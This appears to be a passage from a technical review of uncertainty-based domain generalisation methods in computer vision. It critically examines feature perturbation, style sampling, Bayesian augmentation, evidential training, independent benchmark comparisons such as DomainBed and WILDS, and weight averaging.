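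New methods also add settings, each of which can be tuned to fit the benchmark. Xiao and colleagues write in one place that they chose the mixture in their prior by cross-validation, and in another that they kept the value that worked best on the cartoon domain, the only PACS domain on which their method beat every competitor. The supplement to *CGU-Bayes* justifies both its graph sampler and its number of graphs by accuracy on the unseen domain of Colored MNIST. This amounts to selecting settings with the target data, the oracle rule that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject. Using ten graphs instead of three raised accuracy on the unseen domain from 63.3% to 70.5%, but on the familiar domains only from 72.5% to 72.8%, so a developer without target data would have had almost no reason to prefer ten.

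## Experiments with uncertainty in features, synthetic domains and evidence

Bayesian weights and sampled causal graphs represent uncertainty in the model. Several other methods put uncertainty into the training data. They alter images or hidden features during training to imitate domains the developer has no images of, and they learn or estimate how large the changes should be.

Training on altered copies of the images (data augmentation) often raises accuracy on new domains without estimating any uncertainty, so a gain over ERM doesn't show that an uncertainty estimate was useful. The most direct check is to replace the estimate with random noise of the same average size. If accuracy stays the same, the added variety explains the gain.

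### Perturbing features from a single source

Qiao and Peng (2021), in *Uncertainty-guided Model Generalization to Unseen Domains*, work with only one source domain. They attach a small auxiliary network to the classifier. For an image with hidden features h, it outputs the mean μ and spread σ of a Gaussian distribution, draws a perturbation e from it and computes

h⁺ = h + Softplus(e), where Softplus(e) = ln(1 + exp(e))

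The altered features form a synthetic domain S⁺. The auxiliary network learns to make this domain difficult by maximising

L(θ; S⁺) − β‖z − z⁺‖²

L is the classification loss, and z and z⁺ are the classifier's final-layer outputs for the original and altered features. The first term rewards perturbations that cause mistakes. The second keeps the altered image close enough to the original that its label should still be right.

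The method also softens the labels. It mixes the original features with the altered ones in proportions λ and 1 − λ, and mixes their labels in the same proportions. It sometimes moves a little probability from the true class to the others in the label for the altered features. A second part of the auxiliary network chooses the distribution of λ from μ and σ, so the same numbers control both the features and the labels.

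Each training step updates a temporary copy of the classifier on source images, then measures that copy's loss on the synthetic domain. The gradient of this loss updates the original classifier and the auxiliary network. Training therefore favours parameters that still work on the synthetic domain after an update on source images.

For their main test, Qiao and Peng trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other collections of digits: photographs of house numbers (SVHN), MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M), computer-generated digits (SYN) and scanned post (USPS). Their method averaged 61.3% accuracy, compared with 49.3% for ERM and 59.5% for M-ADA, the group's earlier method. The 1.8-point lead over M-ADA came entirely from SYN, where the new method was 8.1 points better. On the other three collections, it was 0.3 points worse on average.

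On corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 83.4% with one network and from 69.2% to 79.6% with another. The largest gains, about 20 points, were on noise corruptions, while accuracy on brightness and contrast changes fell slightly. The method perturbs only the output of the first convolutional layer in these experiments, so plain noise augmentation would produce roughly the same pattern.

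The ablations show which parts matter. The table gives percentage accuracy, with corrupted CIFAR-10 at its highest severity.

| Version | Digits | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.3 ± 0.7 | 70.2 ± 0.6 |
| Learned mean, spread fixed at 1 | 60.7 ± 0.7 | 69.5 ± 0.6 |
| Mean fixed at 0, learned spread | 60.5 ± 0.8 | 69.1 ± 0.6 |
| Learned mean, no sampling | 59.7 ± 0.7 | 67.0 ± 0.6 |
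| Mean fixed at 0, spread fixed at 1 | 51.0 ± 0.4 | 64.0 ± 0.2 |
| No adversarial training | 51.8 ± 0.7 | 60.0 ± 0.6 |
| No label mixing | 60.6 ± 0.8 | 67.4 ± 0.6 |
| Label mixing with a fixed distribution | 60.9 ± 1.1 | 69.4 ± 0.6 |

Qiao and Peng interpret the spread σ as uncertainty, but fixing it at 1 lowers performance by only 0.6 or 0.7 points, about as much as the variation between runs. On Digits, a perturbation with no randomness still achieves 10.4 of the 12.0 points gained over ERM. Without adversarial training, however, most of the gain disappears, and on corrupted CIFAR-10 the learned distribution does 4 points worse than standard Gaussian noise. The gain therefore depends mainly on searching for perturbations that cause mistakes.

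Standard noise did poorly on Digits, but its spread was fixed at 1 rather than matched to that of the learned perturbation. Learning the spread while keeping the mean at 0 raised the score by 9.5 points. The learned spreads may help because they differ between features or images, or simply because 1 was a bad choice for all of them. Noise with the same average spread as the learned perturbation would separate these explanations, but the ablations don't include it. Softplus outputs only positive numbers, so if the standard noise passes through it, as the formula implies, the noise raises every feature by about 0.8 on average, in addition to varying it randomly.

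*Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (Peng, Qiao and Zhao, 2021) is an extended version of the work that compares the method with its predecessor. The predecessor alters the images themselves and has no learned distribution. It uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild source images, and its objective includes a term that rewards altered images the autoencoder rebuilds badly. On Digits, adversarial images gave 55.4% accuracy without this term and 59.5% with it, while the newer method gave 61.3%.

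The autoencoder's error measures how much each image differs from the source, so it could count as an estimate of domain uncertainty. But it adds 4.1 points by pushing the synthetic images further from the source, which makes the data more varied. The final 1.8 points aren't due to uncertainty alone either, because the newer method also perturbs features instead of pixels and mixes labels. Removing the autoencoder has a clearer benefit, cutting training time from 23.7 to 16.4 minutes and the number of parameters by a quarter.

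Both versions also improved segmentation (labelling every pixel) on simulated street scenes. For models trained on scenes of a motorway at dawn, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 18.7% with ERM, 22.3% with the predecessor and 23.5% with the newer method. Most of that gain also came without the learned distribution.

Qiao and Peng chose the number of perturbations per step and the constant β by average accuracy on the four unseen digit collections. This is the oracle rule again, so a developer with no target images would probably score somewhat below 61.3%.

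### A score for the new domain

The auxiliary network remains available after training, and Qiao and Peng use it to measure uncertainty about a whole domain. Their normalised domain uncertainty score for a target domain T and source domain S is

|σ(T) − σ(S)| / σ(S)

Suppose the average spread is 0.20 on source images. A target domain with an average of 0.26 gets a score of 0.3, and one with an average of 0.50 gets 1.5. A third domain with an average of 0.10 gets 0.5. Because of the absolute value, the third domain counts as more uncertain than the first, even though the auxiliary network outputs a smaller spread for it. The score therefore measures how much the average spread differs from its source value, in either direction.

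Qiao and Peng compared the score with the variance of a Bayesian network's outputs over 30 samples. The two were consistent on Digits and corrupted CIFAR-10, and the score was about ten times faster to compute because it needs only one pass through the auxiliary network. They don't report how the score correlates with the loss of accuracy, so their experiments don't establish how well it predicts failure. If the Bayesian variance is too low on some domain, a score that agrees with it will also be too low.

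Accuracy on the four digit collections ranged from 77.4% on USPS to 43.3% on SVHN, so a useful uncertainty score should be much higher for SVHN than for USPS. Even a perfect ranking of the four would be weak evidence, because a random score would order them correctly one time in 24. The 15 corruptions at five severities would make a better test.

There is also no strong reason to expect σ to track errors on real domains, because the auxiliary network learns σ by disrupting the classifier on source images, and training never compares σ with errors on another real domain.

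### Sampling the style of an image

*Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2022) introduces DSU (Domain Shifts with Uncertainty), which needs no auxiliary network. A convolutional network's hidden layer consists of many channels, each a grid of numbers. The mean and standard deviation of a channel's grid carry information about the image's style, such as colour, texture and contrast. DSU alters these two statistics, treating each as a Gaussian variable.

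For one channel, let μ(x) and σ(x) be the mean and standard deviation for image x. A training batch contains B images, and the variance of the means over the batch is

Σ_μ² = (1/B) Σ_b (μ(x_b) − average of μ)²

Σ_σ² is the same quantity for the standard deviations. DSU then draws two independent standard Gaussian numbers, ε₁ and ε₂, and sets

new mean β = μ(x) + ε₁Σ_μ, and new standard deviation γ = σ(x) + ε₂Σ_σ

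Each value x in the channel becomes γ(x − μ)/σ + β. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 for one image, and these vary over the batch by 0.5 and 0.2. If the draws are 1.2 and −0.5, the new mean β is 2.6 and the new standard deviation γ is 0.9, so a value of 3.0 becomes 3.5. The pattern within the channel stays the same, but its level and contrast change.

Li and colleagues insert this step at six points in the network, apply it with a probability of 0.5 and switch it off at test time. It adds no parameters and uses no domain labels.

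Σ_μ and Σ_σ measure how much style varies within a batch of training images. They are the same for every image in the batch and aren't used in prediction, so they can't show which test image or domain is unfamiliar. DSU uses them to imitate new domains, which assumes that styles will change most in the channels where they already vary. It doesn't alter a channel whose statistics are the same for every training image, so it doesn't prepare the network for changes in directions that never varied in training. Changes of this kind made exact Bayesian averaging fail on noisy digits.

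With ResNet-18, DSU raised average accuracy on PACS from 79.0% to 84.1%. Accuracy rose by 9.3 points on art paintings, 8.9 on sketches and 2.9 on cartoons, but fell by 0.6 on photographs. On Office-Home, the average rose from 64.4% to 66.1%, with a gain of 6.5 points on clipart and a loss of 1.1 on real-world images. Li and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network does better on photographs because it keeps more of what it learned from ImageNet.

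DSU also helped in other vision tasks. For a segmentation network trained on scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and tested on real streets, it raised the overlap score from 37.0% to 43.1%. In finding the same person in images from different cameras, it raised average precision from 25.8% to 32.0% when the network was trained on one dataset and tested on another, and from 26.7% to 32.4% when the two datasets were swapped.

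### Which part of the estimate matters

Li and colleagues tested several replacements for the estimated spread. The table gives accuracy on PACS and the overlap score for street scenes, both in per cent.

| Random shift in the statistics | PACS | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0 | 37.0 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 76.9 | 38.2 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 | 81.2 | 39.8 |
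| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.01 | 79.3 | 40.1 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.001 | 79.1 | 38.9 |
| Gaussian, average estimate shared by all channels | 80.2 | 39.3 |
| Uniform between −Σ and Σ | 81.9 | 41.6 |
| DSU | 84.1 | 43.1 |

The version of DSU with one estimate shared across channels comes closest to a test with noise of equal size, because it keeps the average estimated spread and removes only the differences between channels. It scored 3.9 points lower than DSU on PACS, losing most of DSU's 5.1-point gain. This is the best evidence among the methods in this group that an estimate contributes something beyond random variety.

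The estimate reflects each channel's scale as well as uncertainty about the domain, so either could explain why it helps. If one channel has values around 10 with a spread of 1 over the batch, and another has values around 0.1 with a spread of 0.01, the average spread is about 0.5. The shared version then shifts the second channel by about fifty times its normal variation, which could ruin the channel regardless of how domains differ. A fairer control would make the noise proportional to each channel's typical size, but the ablations don't include one.

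The comparison with uniform noise has a similar flaw. Li and colleagues attribute the Gaussian's advantage to its unlimited range. But a uniform variable between −Σ and Σ has a standard deviation of only 0.58Σ, so the two versions differ in the noise's size as well as its shape.

MixStyle, an earlier method, blends the statistics of two training images and estimates no uncertainty. It scored 82.8% on PACS, a gain of 3.8 points compared with DSU's 5.1, and 65.5% on Office-Home, a gain of 1.1 points compared with DSU's 1.7. MixStyle differs from DSU mainly in that its blended statistics stay within the range of the training images. If a channel's means in a batch run from 1 to 3, MixStyle produces a value between 1 and 3, whereas DSU can produce 3.5.

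Reducing the batch size from 64 images to 16 raised the baseline's accuracy on PACS from 79.0% to 81.0%, a larger change than DSU's 1.3-point lead over MixStyle. DSU still beat the baseline by 3.9 to 5.1 points at every batch size tested, so the evidence that it improves on ordinary training is much stronger than the evidence that it improves on other augmentation.

Results on corrupted ImageNet images are similar. DSU reduced a standard measure of error, on which AlexNet scores 100, from 76.2 to 73.4, but only from 65.0 to 64.1 when the network already used APR, an augmentation method that recombines frequency components of images. The two methods' benefits apparently overlap, as one would expect if both work by adding variety.

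Later papers have extended the idea more than they have tested its explanation. *Modeling Uncertain Feature Representation for Domain Generalization* (2023) again treats feature statistics as uncertain during training, and *PatchDSU* (2025) adapts the method to recognising spoken keywords.

### Generating images with a Bayesian network

*Adversarial Bayesian Augmentation for Single-Source Domain Generalization* (Cheng, Gokhale and Yang, 2023) introduces ABA, which passes each training image through a small convolutional network with Gaussian weights to produce an altered image of the same size. The classifier is an ordinary network, so only the image-altering network has uncertain weights.

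At each training step, the generator starts from random weights and takes ten steps that make the classifier's predictions worse. ABA then samples the weights twice to produce two altered versions of each image. The classifier learns to label the first version correctly and to give similar predictions for the original and both altered versions. If these three predictions are p₀, p₁ and p₂ and their average is p̄, the second goal adds the following penalty to the loss, multiplied by 3 in the Digits and PACS experiments:

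KL[p₀ ‖ p̄] + KL[p₁ ‖ p̄] + KL[p₂ ‖ p̄]

Cheng and colleagues present the generator's training as variational inference, but ABA moves the generator's weights to increase the quantity that variational inference minimises. The resulting distribution favours weights that make the correct labels improbable, and the formula, taken literally, also pushes it away from the prior. It is therefore a distribution over difficult alterations, not a posterior, and its spread doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty.

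Two earlier methods are useful comparisons. RandConv filters each image with random weights from a fixed distribution and involves no learning. ALT trains its generator adversarially but uses ordinary weights instead of Gaussian ones. The table gives average accuracy on the target domains over five runs. ALT and ABA have five layers here, and RandConv has one. AdvBNN is an adversarially trained classifier with Bayesian weights.

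| Method | Digits | PACS | Living17 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.5 | 54.3 | 71.0 | 86.4 |
| AdvBNN | 51.9 | 51.9 | 60.8 | 84.0 |
| RandConv | 72.9 | 60.3 | 61.2 | 87.7 |
| ALT | 72.5 | 63.6 | 72.4 | 86.8 |
| ABA | 74.8 | 66.0 | 72.5 | 88.2 |

The PACS figures are much lower than usual because the classifier trained on one style and was tested on the other three. Living17 consists of 17 groups of ImageNet photographs, each with four subclasses. The classifier trained on two subclasses from each group and had to recognise the other two as members of the same group. For example, a model might learn "dog" from labradors and be tested on huskies. For Camelyon17, the classifier trained on tissue images from three hospitals and was tested on images from two others.

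The generators are directly comparable when each has a single layer. On Digits, RandConv scored 72.9%, ALT 70.2% and ABA 74.6%, so RandConv's fixed randomness alone achieved 19.4 points of ABA's 21.1-point gain over ERM. On PACS, RandConv scored 60.3%, ALT 61.9% and ABA 64.6%, and fixed randomness achieved 6.1 points of ABA's 10.4-point gain. ABA beat ALT by 4.3 points on Digits and 2.8 on PACS.

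This advantage is good evidence that sampled weights helped on those two datasets. It doesn't show that their learned variance was important, because adding random noise of the same size to ALT's weights might have helped just as much. Combining ABA with RandConv brought little or no improvement. With one layer, the combination left accuracy on Digits at 74.5% and reduced it on PACS to 63.6%, probably because the two methods supply similar variety.

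The advantage was less clear on the other datasets, for which Cheng and colleagues reused their PACS settings. On Living17, ABA beat ALT by 0.14 points, well below the run-to-run variation of about 0.6 to 0.8. On Camelyon17, ABA led by 1.4 points, with run-to-run variation of 1.9 points for ABA and 0.8 for ALT.

AdvBNN, which puts Bayesian weights in the classifier, was less accurate than ERM on all four datasets, by 1.6 to 10.2 points. Adversarial training may have caused some of that loss, and on PACS only the linear layers were Bayesian. Still, Bayesian weights helped in ABA, where they produced new training images, but not in AdvBNN.

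### How much variety alone achieves

Comparing two of these papers gives the strongest evidence for variety. RandConv scored 72.9% on Digits without estimating any uncertainty, 11.6 points more than Qiao and Peng's method. Both experiments used 10,000 MNIST digits for training and the same four collections for testing. They weren't identical, and ERM scored 4.2 points higher in the later one, but that difference accounts for less than half of the 11.6-point gap.

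Random filters worked better than random feature noise, which reached only 51.0% on the same test. Performance probably depends on whether the alterations resemble the difference between the domains and leave the label intact. Digits in MNIST-M and SVHN differ from MNIST mainly in colour, texture and background, and a random filter changes an image's colours and local texture while largely preserving its shapes. Independent noise in each feature resembles none of these changes.

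RandConv was a poor match for Living17, where it reduced accuracy on the target subclasses by 9.8 points and on the familiar ones from 95.8% to 87.2%. Telling kinds of animal apart probably depends on the colours and textures that random filters destroy. ABA and ALT both avoided this loss, so the protection came from training the generator and not from ABA's Gaussian weights.

The developer of any method that imitates unseen domains doesn't know which alterations will match the target, and an uncertainty estimate computed from source images can't identify them. The estimate can set the scale of the alterations, as the channel estimates in DSU seem to do, but the developer still decides what kind of change to simulate.

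### Training the evidence directly

In *Domain generalization via domain uncertainty shrinkage*, Chu, Pan and colleagues (2026) train an evidential network with a regularisation term that acts on the parameters of its Dirichlet output to reduce domain uncertainty. The method needs no extra network components, and they report that it is effective on several real-world datasets in DomainBed.

The regularisation term can improve accuracy only if it changes the relative sizes of the Dirichlet parameters, for example by changing the features that the network learns. Lowering the reported uncertainty isn't enough, because multiplying every parameter by ten divides the usual evidential uncertainty by ten without changing the predicted label. Added variety in the training images isn't the obvious explanation for a gain either, because the term acts on the network's outputs.

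Many regularisers do this without using uncertainty. The informative comparisons are therefore with the same evidential network without the new term, and with an ordinary network regularised to a similar degree, for example by softening its labels. Training a network to report less domain uncertainty would also make its output less useful as a warning if the reduction carried over to unfamiliar images. Critics already doubt that evidential networks reliably give such warnings.

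Chu and colleagues support the method with a PAC-Bayesian bound, which is an upper limit on the error of a randomly chosen model. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In a common form of the bound, P is a distribution over models fixed before training and Q is the distribution after training. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n independent training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

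R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √[(KL[Q ‖ P] + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)]

R̂(Q) is the average error on the training examples, and R(Q) is the expected error on new examples from the same distribution. The bound is small if the models fit the training data and training hasn't moved Q far from P.

The bound is difficult to apply to domain generalisation because it requires a single distribution. With 7,000 images, δ = 0.05 and the most favourable case of Q = P, the square root is only 0.02, but the bound then covers only new images from the source domains. To cover unseen domains, one can assume that domains are drawn independently from some distribution of domains. Each source domain then counts as one example, so n is 3 for PACS and the square root rises to 0.84. Even for a model with no errors on the three source domains, the bound would guarantee only that the error is at most 84%. A bound can avoid this by assuming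 more about how the domains are related, but the guarantee then depends on those assumptions.

Chu and colleagues show that their regularisation lowers their bound under certain conditions, and conclude that it improves generalisation to unseen domains. This doesn't follow, because the true error could rise from 15% to 20% even as the bound falls from 90% to 80%. The theory gives a reason to try the method, but any evidence of higher accuracy has to come from the experiments.

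Evidence can also be used to combine classifiers that are each trained on a different source domain. Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine independent pieces of evidence, lets each classifier leave part of its belief unassigned. Suppose that, for a sketch, a classifier trained on photographs assigns a belief of 0.1 to "giraffe" and 0.2 to "dog", leaving 0.7 unassigned. A classifier trained on cartoons assigns 0.7 to "giraffe" and 0.1 to "dog", leaving 0.2 unassigned. The rule multiplies compatible beliefs, discards contradictory ones and rescales the rest, which gives 0.68 for "giraffe", 0.15 for "dog" and 0.16 unassigned.

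The result is good because the photograph classifier left most of its belief unassigned. If it had given "dog" 0.8 and "giraffe" 0.1, the combined belief would have been 0.58 for "dog" and 0.37 for "giraffe". A plain average is also a necessary baseline, because it gives the same label in the first case without Dempster's rule. Splitting each classifier's unassigned belief equally between the two classes and averaging gives "giraffe" 0.625.

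## Independent comparisons of accuracy under shift

Method developers reported most of the accuracy gains described so far. A few studies compared many methods under one protocol without promoting any of them.

### Equal tuning in DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight specialised methods on seven datasets in 2020. Every method used the same backbone and data augmentation. For each method and held-out domain, they drew 20 random combinations of settings, trained a network with each, and used a selection rule to choose one. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, so their error bars reflect randomness in both the search for settings and the training. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

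ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy over the seven datasets when settings were chosen on held-out images from the source domains. The best specialised method, CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains, averaged 67.2%. The worst, DRO, which gives more weight to domains with larger errors, averaged 65.5%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any of the three selection rules.

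The differences were larger on individual datasets. MMD, which also aligns feature distributions, scored 2.1 points higher than ERM on TerraIncognita, but this lead is less than 1.5 standard errors. DRO scored 7.5 points lower than ERM on DomainNet.

ERM also beat the best published averages that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had collected for PACS, VLCS and Office-Home. They suspect that the larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning explain this, and note that other methods might gain from the same changes. Network size matters a great deal here. With ResNet-50, ERM alone roughly matched the PACS score that Xiao and colleagues reached with two Bayesian layers and ResNet-18.

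DomainBed's first results show how easily a weak baseline can create an apparent gain. They don't test Bayesian methods, because none of the eight specialised methods represents uncertainty.

### Choosing a model without target data

The selection rule can also change how the methods rank. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which the same linear classifier is best in every source domain. It ranked eighth of the nine methods when the settings were chosen using held-out source images, and second when the oracle rule chose them using target images.

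Colored MNIST accounts for IRM's rise under oracle selection, which chooses models using target-domain data. Averaged over that dataset's three target domains, IRM's accuracy was 51.8% with source selection and 70.2% with oracle selection, while ERM's was 52.0% and 58.5%. On the other six datasets, ERM stayed ahead even with oracle selection, averaging 70.7% to IRM's 69.0% or so.

The 20 candidates therefore included good IRM networks, but these couldn't be identified from the source images. When the training data come from the two domains with the misleading colour, colour also predicts the label better than shape on the spare source images, so selection on those images favours a network that uses colour. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) also attributes poor choices to misleading correlations in the validation images, although it does so to motivate its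 own selection rule.

Selection matters even if no feature is misleading. Suppose that 20 networks trained with one method are equally accurate on the source domains, and that their target accuracies follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. Source selection then amounts to picking a network at random, which gives the average target accuracy in expectation. Oracle selection picks the network with the highest target accuracy, which is on average 3.7 points higher. For a method with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference is 7.5 points. Oracle selection therefore favours methods with more variable accuracy, and a method can rank first under it without being better on average.

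Holding out one source domain at a time doesn't solve the problem. With this approach, MMD averaged 64.7% accuracy and ERM 63.8%, but without Colored MNIST, ERM led by 68.7% to 68.4%.

### An early comparison on corrupted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran an early large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on copies of the test images with 16 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The methods included an ordinary network, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, an ensemble of ten networks, and temperature scaling. Temperature scaling divides all class scores by one constant fitted on validation images, which changes the confidence but never the predicted label.

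Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption increased. Ensembles were the most accurate under shift and had the lowest calibration error under strong corruption. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on familiar and mildly corrupted images, but its calibration error rose sharply under strong corruption.

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many parameters as one network, and this alone might explain its lead. Ovadia and colleagues checked this by doubling the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks. The wider networks did no better under medium or strong corruption. An ensemble of five networks was enough for most of the gain.

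A method can predict better probabilities than others without being more accurate. On MNIST, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the clean test digits. When the digits were strongly rotated or shifted, the methods had similar accuracy, but variational inference was less often confidently wrong and had by far the best Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label.

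These shifts are all artificial changes to familiar test images, so they are a weak guide to performance on images from a new place or a new camera.

### Bayesian methods on natural shifts

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) moved the comparison to shifts that occur in practice. They used six datasets from WILDS, a collection built to study such shifts, and also tested on corrupted CIFAR-10.

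| Dataset | Task | What is new at test time | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 182 animal species in camera-trap photographs | camera locations | ResNet-50 |
| FMoW | 62 kinds of building or land use in satellite images | years | DenseNet-121 |
| RxRx1 | 1,139 genetic treatments in images of cells | experimental batches | ResNet-50 |
| PovertyMap | wealth of an area from satellite images | areas not used in training | ResNet-18 |
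| CivilComments | toxic or non-toxic comments | results reported for the worst group | DistilBERT |
| Amazon | star ratings of written reviews | reviewers | DistilBERT |

DistilBERT is a pretrained language model. The networks for PovertyMap and CIFAR-10 started from random weights, and all the others started from pretrained ones.

The methods included Monte Carlo dropout, a last-layer Laplace approximation, SWAG (Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian) and several forms of variational inference. The simplest of these forms, Bayes by Backprop, gives each weight an independent Gaussian. Seligmann and colleagues applied it only to the last layers of the pretrained networks. SWAG stores the network's weights at intervals late in training and fits a Gaussian to them. The study also combined several networks trained with the same method, such as five SWAG models, each with its own Gaussian.

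The baseline is a single MAP network, which here is essentially ERM. On the unfamiliar test images, this network scored 70.8% on iWildCam, 51.8% on FMoW and 8.3% on RxRx1, with calibration errors of 14.0, 35.3 and 26.2 points respectively. The table gives the change from this baseline in percentage points. A negative change in calibration error is an improvement.

| Method | Accuracy: iWildCam | FMoW | RxRx1 | Calibration error: iWildCam | FMoW | RxRx1 |
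|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +2.6 |
| SWAG | +2.5 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −2.3 | −2.6 | +3.9 |
| Bayes by Backprop | +1.0 | −0.9 | −4.5 | −4.3 | −6.0 | −21.7 |
| Laplace | −1.4 | −14.7 | −7.3 | −8.7 | +9.6 | −16.3 |
| Deep ensemble | +4.4 | +5.1 | +3.9 | −12.1 | −22.5 | −19.1 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | +5.5 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −12.6 | −23.1 | −18.1 |
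| Ensemble of SWAG models | +5.4 | +5.2 | +4.3 | −10.7 | −22.9 | −17.7 |

Using a distribution around one solution improved accuracy little and sometimes reduced it. Combining several networks added about 4 to 5 points on every dataset. Replacing the ensemble's ordinary networks with SWAG or dropout networks changed accuracy by a further −0.1 to +1.1 points. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that applying Bayesian methods to the last layers of a pretrained model significantly improves accuracy, but in their image results most of that improvement comes from the ensembles.

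The small differences between ensembles are also less certain than the reported intervals suggest. For these datasets, the researchers trained six networks and built each ensemble from five of them, leaving out a different one each time. Any two ensembles therefore share four members, so they vary less than independently trained ensembles would.

Rank-1, a version of variational inference that gives each layer several components, raised accuracy on iWildCam from 70.8% to 75.0%. However, its macro F1 score, which counts every species equally, fell from 28.0 to 26.5. This suggests that it did worse on rare species, although the intervals overlap. Deep ensembles raised both measures.

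On PovertyMap, the correlation between predicted and true wealth was 0.49 for a single network and 0.52 for a deep ensemble. The 95% intervals were about ±0.07, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

The Laplace result is poor partly because each prediction averaged only ten draws from the posterior. With 100 draws, accuracy on RxRx1 rose from 1.0% to 6.1%, still below the single network's 8.3%. On FMoW, 100 draws made no difference. The researchers mention that an earlier study got better results on FMoW, probably because it fitted the approximation to networks already trained with ERM on that dataset.

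### Whether ensembles help more on new domains

A deep ensemble might help under domain shift because it is robust to the shift, or because it is a better classifier everywhere. Results on two datasets favour the second explanation. On RxRx1, the ensemble raised accuracy from 10.5% to 15.6% on familiar batches and from 8.3% to 12.2% on new ones, so the gain was no larger under shift. On CIFAR-10, it removed 25% of the errors on clean images and 14% of those on the most heavily corrupted ones.

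The iWildCam results appear to contradict this. Seligmann and colleagues report that ensembles were less accurate than single networks at familiar locations. But most of the ensemble scores in their table for familiar locations are almost identical to those for new locations (75.2% in both cases for the deep ensemble), so they may have copied the wrong results into the table. Only the ensemble of Laplace models has clearly different scores in the two tables, and it was more accurate than a single Laplace model at familiar locations (83.6% compared with 81.0%).

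How these networks normalise their features also affects the domain gap. Batch normalisation rescales each channel using a mean and variance, which at test time usually come from averages stored during training. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, Seligmann and colleagues computed them from each batch of test images instead. This removed the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar images, along with the large variation between runs. The gains reported for other methods over an ordinary network on Camelyon17 may therefore partly reflect a normalisation problem.

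All the networks in the comparison used batch statistics. This is fair to every method, but it uses several unlabelled target images at once, which strict domain generalisation doesn't allow.

### Calibration without accuracy

Calibration error improved more consistently than accuracy, but a useless classifier can also have a low calibration error. On RxRx1, iVON, another variational method, had a calibration error of 0.9 points because it was right 0.3% of the time and its confidence was also very low. Bayes by Backprop reduced the error from 26.2 to 4.5 points on the same dataset, but it also reduced accuracy by more than half.

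Averaging tends to lower confidence, whether or not this improves calibration. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble of SWAG models was underconfident and had a calibration error of 9.9 points, compared with 4.5 for the single MAP network. On the most heavily corrupted images, where the single network was badly overconfident, the ensemble reduced the error from 21.7 points to 8.2. Seligmann and colleagues also report a signed error, accuracy minus confidence, to distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

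They also measured how close each method comes to the true posterior average on CIFAR-10, using the HMC samples from Izmailov and colleagues as the reference. On the most corrupted images, an ensemble of iVON models was closest to HMC and had an accuracy of 65.7%, while the deep ensemble was much further away and reached 73.3%. HMC reached 59.2%, less than the single network's 68.9%. The HMC samples came from a different training setup, so the accuracies aren't strictly comparable, and other researchers have questioned how well the samples represent the posterior. Still, this pattern fits Izmailov and colleagues' explanation of why exact averaging can fail under covariate shift, and it gives no reason to think a closer approximation would have raised accuracy.

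### Averaging weights instead of predictions

If ensembles owe their accuracy to averaging, methods that average without estimating uncertainty should also do well. Weight averaging does this most cheaply. For M networks with weights θ₁, …, θ_M, an ensemble computes

(1/M) Σₘ f(x, θₘ)

while weight averaging computes

f(x, (1/M) Σₘ θₘ)

The ensemble runs every network on each image. Weight averaging combines the networks into one, which takes no more compute to run than any one of them. However, it gives only one prediction per image, so epistemic uncertainty cannot be estimated from disagreement between predictions.

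An ensemble and a single network with the members' averaged weights nearly agree when the members' weights are close together. For example, suppose an ensemble has two members, each of which outputs the product of its two weights. One has weights 2 − d and 2 + d, and the other has the same weights in reverse order. Both output 4 − d², so the ensemble does too. The averaged weights are 2 and 2, which give 4. With d = 0.1 the outputs are 3.99 and 4, but with d = 2 they are 0 and 4. The difference grows with the square of the distance between the members' weights, as Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) prove more generally in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

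*SWAD* (2021) averages weights from a single training run, which keeps them close together. It justifies this by flatness, the idea that a solution generalises better if small changes to its weights hardly raise the loss. *Ensemble of Averages* (2021) averages the predictions of several networks, each using a moving average of its weights. Its experiments on PACS and TerraIncognita also found that accuracy on the unseen domain is unstable during ordinary training and steadier with averaging. Averaging therefore makes a developer who must choose a stopping point from source images less likely to choose badly.

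Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA), the method of Ramé and colleagues, averages the weights of networks from separate training runs. The runs start from the same pretrained network but differ in learning rate, augmentation, image order and other settings. The simplest version averages every run. Another ranks the runs by accuracy on source validation images and adds each one only if the averaged network doesn't get worse. A random search for settings already produces such networks, so DiWA can use the ones a developer would otherwise discard.

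Their theory explains when averaging should help. For squared error and networks trained in the same random way, the expected error on the target is

bias² + variance/M + covariance × (M − 1)/M

plus a term that grows with the distance between the weights. Bias is the error of the average prediction over all possible training runs, variance measures how much single runs differ from that average, and covariance measures how far two runs err in the same direction. Suppose the squared bias is 9, the variance 4 and the covariance 1. One network has an expected error of 13. Averaging five reduces it to 10.6, and no number of networks can bring it below 10. If the covariance were 4, averaging would achieve nothing.

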